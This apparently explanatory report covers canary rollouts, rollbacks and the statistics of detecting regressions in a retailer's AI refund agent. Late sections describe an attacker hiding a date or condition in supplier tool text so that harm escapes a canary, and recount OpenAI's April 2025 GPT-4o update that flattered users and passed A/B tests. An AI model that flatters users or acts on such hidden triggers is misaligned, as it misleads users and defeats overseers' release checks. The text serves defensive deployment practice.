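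No published study seems to measure how many harmful prompt changes a staged rollout catches in live use, or to compare staging with releasing to everyone at once. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that research on canaries concerns ordinary software releases, and that their use for machine-learning models in changing conditions has received little formal study. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes starting new versions at 1–5% of traffic and AWS recommends 5–10%, but these numbers are conventions. AWS treats staging as an advanced practice, placing it at the fourth of five maturity levels in *Prompt and configuration lifecycle management*.

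The main reason to stage a rollout is that a bad release at 5% of traffic harms about a twentieth as many conversations per hour as a full release would. The retailer benefits only if it notices the harm before widening the rollout, which is harder with a small canary because it produces less evidence. Of 200 refunds a day, the canary would handle about ten.

### What a rollback restores

The retailer rolls back by pointing its program at R1 again. This has to restore the complete manifest, because restoring only the old system prompt would leave the new refund description in place. That combination is R2, the version with a 90% look-up rate. AWS sets a target of under five minutes for a rollback and recommends rehearsing every quarter, because a procedure that nobody has used for six months may not work. In Langfuse, users roll back by moving a label to an older prompt, but running programs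 keep their stored copy for about 60 seconds by default.

AWS also distinguishes the previous version from a baseline that the team has declared good. If R5 reached everyone an hour ago and its successor fails, R5 is the previous version but has barely been tested at full scale. The retailer should then return to the baseline, R1.

Restoring R1 changes how the agent handles later requests but doesn't undo what it has already done. If R5 paid 60 refunds before the retailer stopped it, those customers still have the money. The retailer has to find the refunds by their manifest hash, check each against its order, and decide whether to ask for any of the money back. Asking can be awkward when the company's own agent told the customer the refund was due. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends recording such compensating actions along with the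 reason for the rollback.

Some agents save notes between conversations, and these are easy to overlook in a rollback. R5 might have written that a certain customer "gets refunds without an order number". After the rollback, R1 reads that note and may act on it, so the bad release can keep affecting customers after it has stopped running. If the program stores the manifest hash with every note, the retailer can hide all of R5's notes until somebody has checked them. Deleting them all would also lose correct information, such as a new address.

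Conversations in progress have a similar problem. R5 may have promised a refund a minute before the rollback, and that promise will appear in R1's conversation history as if R1 had made it. For a small canary, the easiest solution is to pass these conversations to employees.

### A record that matches what is running

A rollback can also fail halfway. Suppose the program that measures the canary crashes while R5 is live. The release system may record "failed" and stop, leaving R5 in service. The team then believes R1 is running, and if the log takes its manifest hash from the release record, every later comparison is wrong.

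Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines*, propose a fixed order of steps for this situation.

1. Before the new version goes live, the program prepares a rollback to the old one and sets a deadline for the trial.
2. If anything crashes during the trial, it runs the rollback first.
3. Only then does it write the final record, which is "rolled back" if the rollback worked and "failed" if the rollback itself crashed.

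"Failed" therefore means that a person has to check which version is running. The method was tested on software that updates a robot arm's abilities, with crashes caused at twelve points and 50 trials at each. The record matched the running version in all 600 trials, compared with 200 of 600 for a variant that records the failure without rolling back.

The difference is less impressive than it looks. As Qin and colleagues acknowledge, the variant fails by definition because it omits the step that restores the old version. Repeating each crash 50 times adds little, since the program takes the same path every time. The 600 matching records also include 200 failed rollbacks, in which the crash occurred during the rollback itself, so the new version was still live and "failed" was the correct record.

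The method worked as designed at all twelve points. It doesn't address the operating system killing the whole program or whether the new version behaves well. For the retailer, the ordering would take almost no work to adopt, and an alarm on every "failed" record would bring in a person when the log can't be trusted.

### Changes that a supplier makes

The refund description came from a supplier, and customers still need refunds during the weeks the retailer spends testing it. A gateway can keep the approved definition in use during that time. Conversations on R1 receive the old description, those in the canary receive the new one, and both send their calls to the same live server.

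This fails if the server changes its behaviour at the same time, as in the switch from cents to euros. R1 would then send the wrong amounts, so the retailer has to block the tool instead.

A less obvious change in the server's behaviour can also spoil the test. Suppose the server begins to add the delivery charge to every refund on the day it publishes the new description. Both R1 and R5 now refund too much. Because the canary measures only the effect of the wording, it shows no difference between them and R5 passes. A rollback doesn't help either, because the retailer can restore only the old description, not the old server.

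Before the trial, the retailer can look for such changes with the recorded probes of Chen and colleagues and, for refunds, with the payment provider's records. If it is a large enough customer, it can also ask the supplier to keep the old server running at a separate address until the trial ends. R1 would then call the old server and R5 the new one, so the canary would test the whole change and a rollback would reverse it for future refunds.

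## How much traffic does a trial need to reveal a regression?

The retailer's 5% canary handles about ten refunds a day. If the new version skips an order look-up once in the first ten refunds, nobody can tell whether it skips look-ups more often than the old version did or whether this was an isolated error. More sessions make the difference clearer, and a deployer can calculate before the trial how many it will need.

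### False alarms and missed regressions

A trial can mislead the deployer if the canary happens to get unusually difficult or easy customers. Difficult customers can cause a false alarm, where the deployer stops a harmless change, and easy ones can cause a missed regression, where the deployer releases a harmful change.

The significance level is the probability of a false alarm when the two versions are equally good, and researchers usually set it at 5%. A two-sided test splits that 5% evenly between apparent improvements and apparent regressions, so only 2.5% of changes with no effect will look like regressions. Statistical power is the probability of detecting a real regression of a given size. The usual target is 80%, so one in five regressions of that size goes undetected.

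A deployer may well want different values. A false alarm costs some days of delay, while a missed regression reaches every customer.

A trial's power depends on the size of the regression. A trial with 290 sessions on each version has 80% power to detect a fall in the success rate from 80% to 70%, but only about 14% power to detect a fall to 77%. If that trial finds no significant difference, the deployer has learned very little about small regressions.

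### A fall from 80% to 77%

Suppose an agent resolves 80% of its sessions, and the deployer wants to know if a new prompt has lowered this to 77%. That is about the size of the drop that Anthropic found after limiting the length of Claude's answers. The usual formula for comparing two rates in equal groups appears in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*:

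n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

n is the number of sessions in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The values 1.96 and 0.84, which *Statistical primer* lists to three decimals, correspond to 5% two-sided significance and 80% power.

The formula comes from the standard error of the measured difference, which is the typical size of its chance variation and equals the square root of [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n. If the versions are equally good, the measured difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors only 5% of the time, so the deployer sets the alarm at that threshold. A real fall must be 0.84 standard errors larger than the threshold, or 2.80 in total, to trigger the alarm 80% of the time. Setting the fall equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives the formula.

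In this example, the terms in square brackets are 0.16 and 0.1771, which sum to 0.3371. Dividing by 0.03² and multiplying by 2.80² gives about 2,940 sessions per group. The size of the fall matters most because the formula squares it, so detecting a fall of 1.5 points would take about 11,500 sessions per group.

A canary is usually much smaller than the group on the old version. A hospital study, *The impact of a multifaceted intervention to reduce potentially inappropriate prescribing*, gives a version of the formula for unequal groups, which divides the control group's term by the ratio of the control group's size to the other group's. With 1% of traffic on the new version and 99% on the old, that ratio is 99 and the canary needs about 1,560 sessions. That is about half as many as it would need with equal groups, because the old version's rate is known almost exactly.

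The hospital study used a one-sided test, which looks for a change in only one direction. For the equal groups, this would reduce the required sample from 2,940 to about 2,320, but it would also raise the share of harmless changes that look like regressions from 2.5% to 5%.

| Share on the new version | Sessions it needs | Time at 100,000 sessions a day | Time at 1,000 sessions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
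| 1% | 1,560 | 1.6 days | 156 days |
| 5% | 1,620 | 8 hours | 32 days |
| 10% | 1,700 | 4 hours | 17 days |
| 50% | 2,940 | 1.4 hours | 6 days |

At 100,000 sessions a day, a 1% canary collects enough sessions to reveal the regression in under two days. The shorter times in that column are a little misleading, because a trial of an hour and a half includes only customers who write at that time of day. At 1,000 sessions a day, the same canary takes about five months, and by then the model or the customers may also have changed.

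AWS lists A/B tests "without statistical discipline" among the common mistakes, but it advises starting at 5–10% of traffic without specifying a number of sessions. A 5% canary takes eight hours for one of these deployers and a month for the other.

### Options for a small deployer

A small deployer can send more traffic to the new version. With an equal split, the trial would finish in six days, but 2,940 sessions would use the new prompt instead of 1,560. If the new prompt is three points worse, that means about 88 additional failures instead of 47. That increase may be acceptable for an agent that only answers questions, but it is harder to justify for one that makes payments.

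The deployer can also measure a behavior that the change affects more directly. In the earlier example, the supplier's refund description lowered the share of refunds preceded by a look-up from 98% to 90%. A 5% canary needs about 112 refunds to detect this drop, which takes 11 days at ten refunds a day. The overall success rate might hardly change in that time.

A third option is to look for small regressions offline, where both versions can attempt the same tasks. Suppose each version attempts 1,000 tasks once, with these results:

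| | New version succeeds | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version succeeds | 750 | 50 |
| Old version fails | 20 | 180 |

The old version succeeds on 800 tasks and the new one on 770. If the deployer compares only these totals, the difference is 1.63 standard errors, too small to trigger an alarm. But the versions had different results on only 70 tasks, and the old version succeeded on 50 of them. If the two were equally good, those 70 tasks would split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 50 to 20 would occur less than once in 1,000 trials. This comparison is called McNemar's test. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) packages it, along with other tests, into a free Python library for comparing evaluation results.

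Pairing helps because some tasks are hard for any version. With separate sets of tasks, one version may get more of the hard ones by chance, but with shared tasks that can't happen. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, expresses this as

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is large when two versions tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. In the example above, the variance of the difference is 0.0691 instead of 0.3371, so about 600 shared tasks would be enough to detect the three-point fall. If the versions' results were unrelated, the covariance would be zero and pairing would not reduce the variance.

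Real agents probably agree less often than those in this example. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that the paired variance was usually close to the variance of a single model's results. At an 80% success rate, that variance is 0.16, so the trial would need about 1,400 tasks. Most of the pairs were different models, so two versions of one agent might agree more often.

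Much of the remaining disagreement is variation between runs of the same model, and averaging several runs of each task reduces it. Wang gives the example of a model that solves half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. A difference typically had to reach 11 points to be significant without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging. For 80% power, the real difference would have to be about 1.4 times these thresholds.

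Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature to get steadier results, because the deployer would then be testing behaviour that customers don't get. A lower temperature makes the model's choices less random, but it can also make results vary more from task to task. In one of his examples, it triples the variance that averaging can't remove.

The cost of offline tests depends heavily on the agent. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a ten-point fall takes about 100 trials per scenario. With 50 scenarios, one check would take 5,000 trials and cost $25,000 to $75,000 at $5 to $15 a trial. His own 7,605 trials cost $227, or about three cents each. At that price, running 1,400 tasks under both versions would cost $84, and writing the tasks would be the larger expense.

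### Failures that are too rare to count

If a new prompt makes the agent refund the wrong customer in one session out of 10,000, the success rate falls by a hundredth of a percentage point. No canary will detect a drop that small, so the deployer has to check for wrong refunds directly.

If the failure has probability r in each session, the probability of n sessions without one is (1 − r)^n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* uses this expression for side effects that don't appear in a small medical trial. With r = 0.0001, a deployer needs about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. A canary that receives 1% of sessions reaches that number in 30 days if the deployer has 100,000 sessions a day, and in about eight years if it has 1,000.

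A related shortcut, the rule of three, says that if a trial of n sessions has no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it to medical reviewers for checking claims that a drug was safe because nobody in the trial was harmed. After a canary of 1,560 sessions with no wrong refunds, the true rate could still be as high as one in 520 sessions. At 100,000 sessions a day, that would mean about 190 wrong refunds daily after the full release.

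Both calculations depend on somebody recognising the failure when it happens, and a customer who receives a stranger's refund may not complain. A regression is also harder to detect if the old version sometimes makes the same mistake, because the deployer then has to compare two very small rates. Distinguishing a failure rate of one in 10,000 from two in 10,000 would take about 235,000 sessions in each group.

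It makes more sense to prevent harms this rare in the program than to measure them. The retailer's program can check that the order belongs to the customer before it issues any refund, and this check works from the first session.

### Checking the canary every day

The sample-size formula assumes that the deployer checks the result once, after the last session. But people check a canary constantly, because its purpose is to stop a bad release early. Each check is another chance for random variation to cross the limit.

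*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports a Netflix simulation of 100 trials in which both versions behaved identically. Two standard tests, each set to a 5% false-alarm rate, were run after every pair of observations, up to 5,000 per version. They raised false alarms in 57 and 64 of the trials. Netflix's automated canary system, Kayenta, relied on tests of this kind, and its developers ran them repeatedly to catch problems sooner.

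A sequential test controls the false-alarm rate however often people check the results. The Netflix method draws a band around each version's measured distribution, wide enough that it should contain the true distribution throughout the trial. The test raises an alarm when the two bands no longer overlap. The trial can also end without an alarm, once the bands are narrow enough to rule out any difference the developers care about. In the 100 simulations, this test raised no false alarms.

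In live use, the test took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped some videos from playing, and 65 seconds to detect an increase in loading times. The researchers estimate that the older approach would have taken at least 30 minutes. But Netflix has far more traffic than most agents, and a test with wider bands needs more data. By the paper's formula, a three-percentage-point difference in success rates would trigger an alarm only after about 36,000 sessions on each version. The method covers the whole distribution of a measure, so a sequential test designed for a single rate should need fewer sessions.

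Other sequential methods suit particular problems better. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) describes one for comparing how many errors each version produces. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) describes one that adjusts for facts known before the trial, and finds that the adjustment shortened a streaming company's canary. The retailer could adjust for whether a customer's parcel was already late, since those conversations are harder under any version.

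A simpler option for a small deployer is to plan five checks in advance and use a 1% significance level at each. This keeps the total false-alarm rate at or below 5%, but the trial needs about 4,400 sessions per group instead of 2,940.

### Many metrics

Watching many metrics raises the chance of a false alarm, just as checking many times does. If the retailer watches 20 unrelated metrics at a 5% significance level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

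Chandrahas shows the effect on a published table of nine models' scores on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons. He corrected for all of them with Holm's method, which requires the strongest evidence for the most significant result and less for each one after it. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking would have been significant by the formula for two rates if tested alone, but were not after the correction. He had only the models' total scores, so he couldn't use a paired test, which might have confirmed some of these gaps.

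Correcting for many metrics makes regressions harder to detect. With ten metrics and a significance level of 0.5% for each, the retailer would need about 5,000 sessions per group. It is better to choose two or three metrics before the trial and stop the release on statistical grounds only if one of those regresses. The others can still be useful for deciding what to investigate.

A team that tests several candidate manifests on the same tasks also has more comparisons to make. It could use the method in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), which extends Miller's paired method to more than two models.

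### Sessions from the same customer

The formula also treats every session as independent. A customer who contacts the retailer four times about one lost parcel will probably have four good sessions or four bad ones, so the fourth adds little new information.

If each customer has m sessions, the number of sessions needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the design effect. The correlation ρ is 0 when the outcomes of a customer's sessions are unrelated and 1 when they are always the same. With four sessions per customer and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, so the 1% canary needs 3,900 sessions instead of 1,560.

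Offline tests that repeat each task have this problem too, because runs of the same task tend to give similar results. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) ran every programming task 13 times and found design effects between 2.4 and 12.4. In the worst case, 13 runs of a task gave barely more information than one. Similarly, Miller found that treating questions as independent made the standard error a third of its correct size on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

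To avoid counting repeated runs as new tasks, the deployer can calculate one success rate per customer, or one per task, and compare those rates. Repeated runs still reduce the random variation within each task.

### A harmed group behind a good average

As with the test tasks, an average over live sessions can hide damage. Suppose a tenth of the retailer's customers are businesses, and a new prompt lowers their success rate from 80% to 60% while raising everyone else's from 80% to 82%. The overall rate falls only from 80% to 79.8%, which is too small a drop to stop a release.

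*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) warns about the same effect in drug trials, where an average can hide particularly vulnerable patients. Lindon and colleagues give an example from streaming, where the average time before a video starts can stay the same while the longest delays get longer. Those delays affect viewers with slow connections, who already had the worst service.

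A 20-point fall is large, so the retailer can easily detect the harm by looking at the group separately. In a 1% canary, about 48 sessions with business customers are enough, and these should arrive within the first 480 sessions. But each additional group is another comparison, so the retailer should choose the groups in advance, starting with customers whom the new text treats differently.

Averages can also show a regression that doesn't exist, especially during a staged rollout. Suppose the retailer has 10,000 sessions a week. In the first week, 5% of sessions use the new version, and both versions succeed 80% of the time. In the second week, the new version's share rises to 50%, and a delivery strike lowers both success rates to 60%. Over both weeks, the new version's rate is 61.8% and the old one's is 73.1%. The new version looks 11 points worse only because most of its sessions took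 place during the strike.

Hammad and colleagues describe this danger, known as Simpson's paradox, for researchers who pool several trials. The solution is to compare the two versions within each stage before combining the differences.

### Changes that wait for a date or a condition

More traffic doesn't help if the condition that triggers the harm never occurs during the trial. Suppose the new refund description ends with "from 1 December, an order number is optional". A canary in October could run for a million sessions without a bad refund. On 1 December the text and its hash would be unchanged, but the date in the system prompt would be different, and the agent might start issuing refunds without an order number.

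The rule of three does not help here, because it assumes that future sessions will resemble those in the trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how many patients a trial studied and "for how long", and duration matters more when an effect is delayed.

An honest supplier can easily write such a text, for example to announce a holiday returns policy. An attacker who knows that deployers use canaries has a stronger reason to write one, and can choose a date a few months away. The condition could also be a rare product, a phrase in the customer's message or the name of one company. A remote server can hide the condition in its code, like the servers in the tests by Rostamzadeh and colleagues that began to return false data after a few calls.

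A reviewer can find a condition in the text by reading it, which is a good reason not to let a successful canary replace the review. The retailer can also run its offline tasks with the date set to the end of the month, the holiday season and the following year, and add tasks for every condition that the new text mentions. None of this reveals a condition in a remote server's code. To guard against one, the retailer has to rely on limits that apply on every date, such as refusing any refund larger than the customer's payment.

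### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A trial can have enough sessions and still miss a regression because it measures the wrong thing. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update was a newly trained model rather than a prompt edit, but OpenAI had tested it with checks similar to those in a staged rollout.

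OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why its pre-release checks did not stop a sycophantic model. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and in live A/B tests with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process. It chose the favourable numbers over the testers' doubts and released the model.

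OpenAI judged its live tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers, and usage patterns. People often like being agreed with, so a sycophantic model can do well on all these measures. A test with a hundred times as many users would have measured their approval more precisely and made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

The training probably made this worse. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The live test also judged the model partly by such ratings, so it was poorly suited to reveal that the training had relied on them too much. OpenAI also says that each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, and that the harm may have come from combining them.

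Time was also a factor. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A flattering answer may please someone at first but mislead them for weeks, and a short trial records only the first reaction.

OpenAI monitored the model for two days and concluded on Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to block a launch over behavioural concerns even when A/B tests look good.

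A tester's unease need not always stop a release. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so nobody outside the company can say how reliable such doubts are. But they are easy to investigate. OpenAI could have followed up the testers' remarks with a few hundred test conversations in which a user proposes something foolish, and those would probably have revealed the problem before launch.

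The retailer could make the same mistake with its refund agent. If the agent grants every refund, customers will rate it highly and fewer will ask for an employee. The retailer therefore needs, for each harm it fears, a metric that would get worse if the harm occurred. For careless refunds, that could be the share of refunds issued without an order look-up, or the number the finance team later has to correct.
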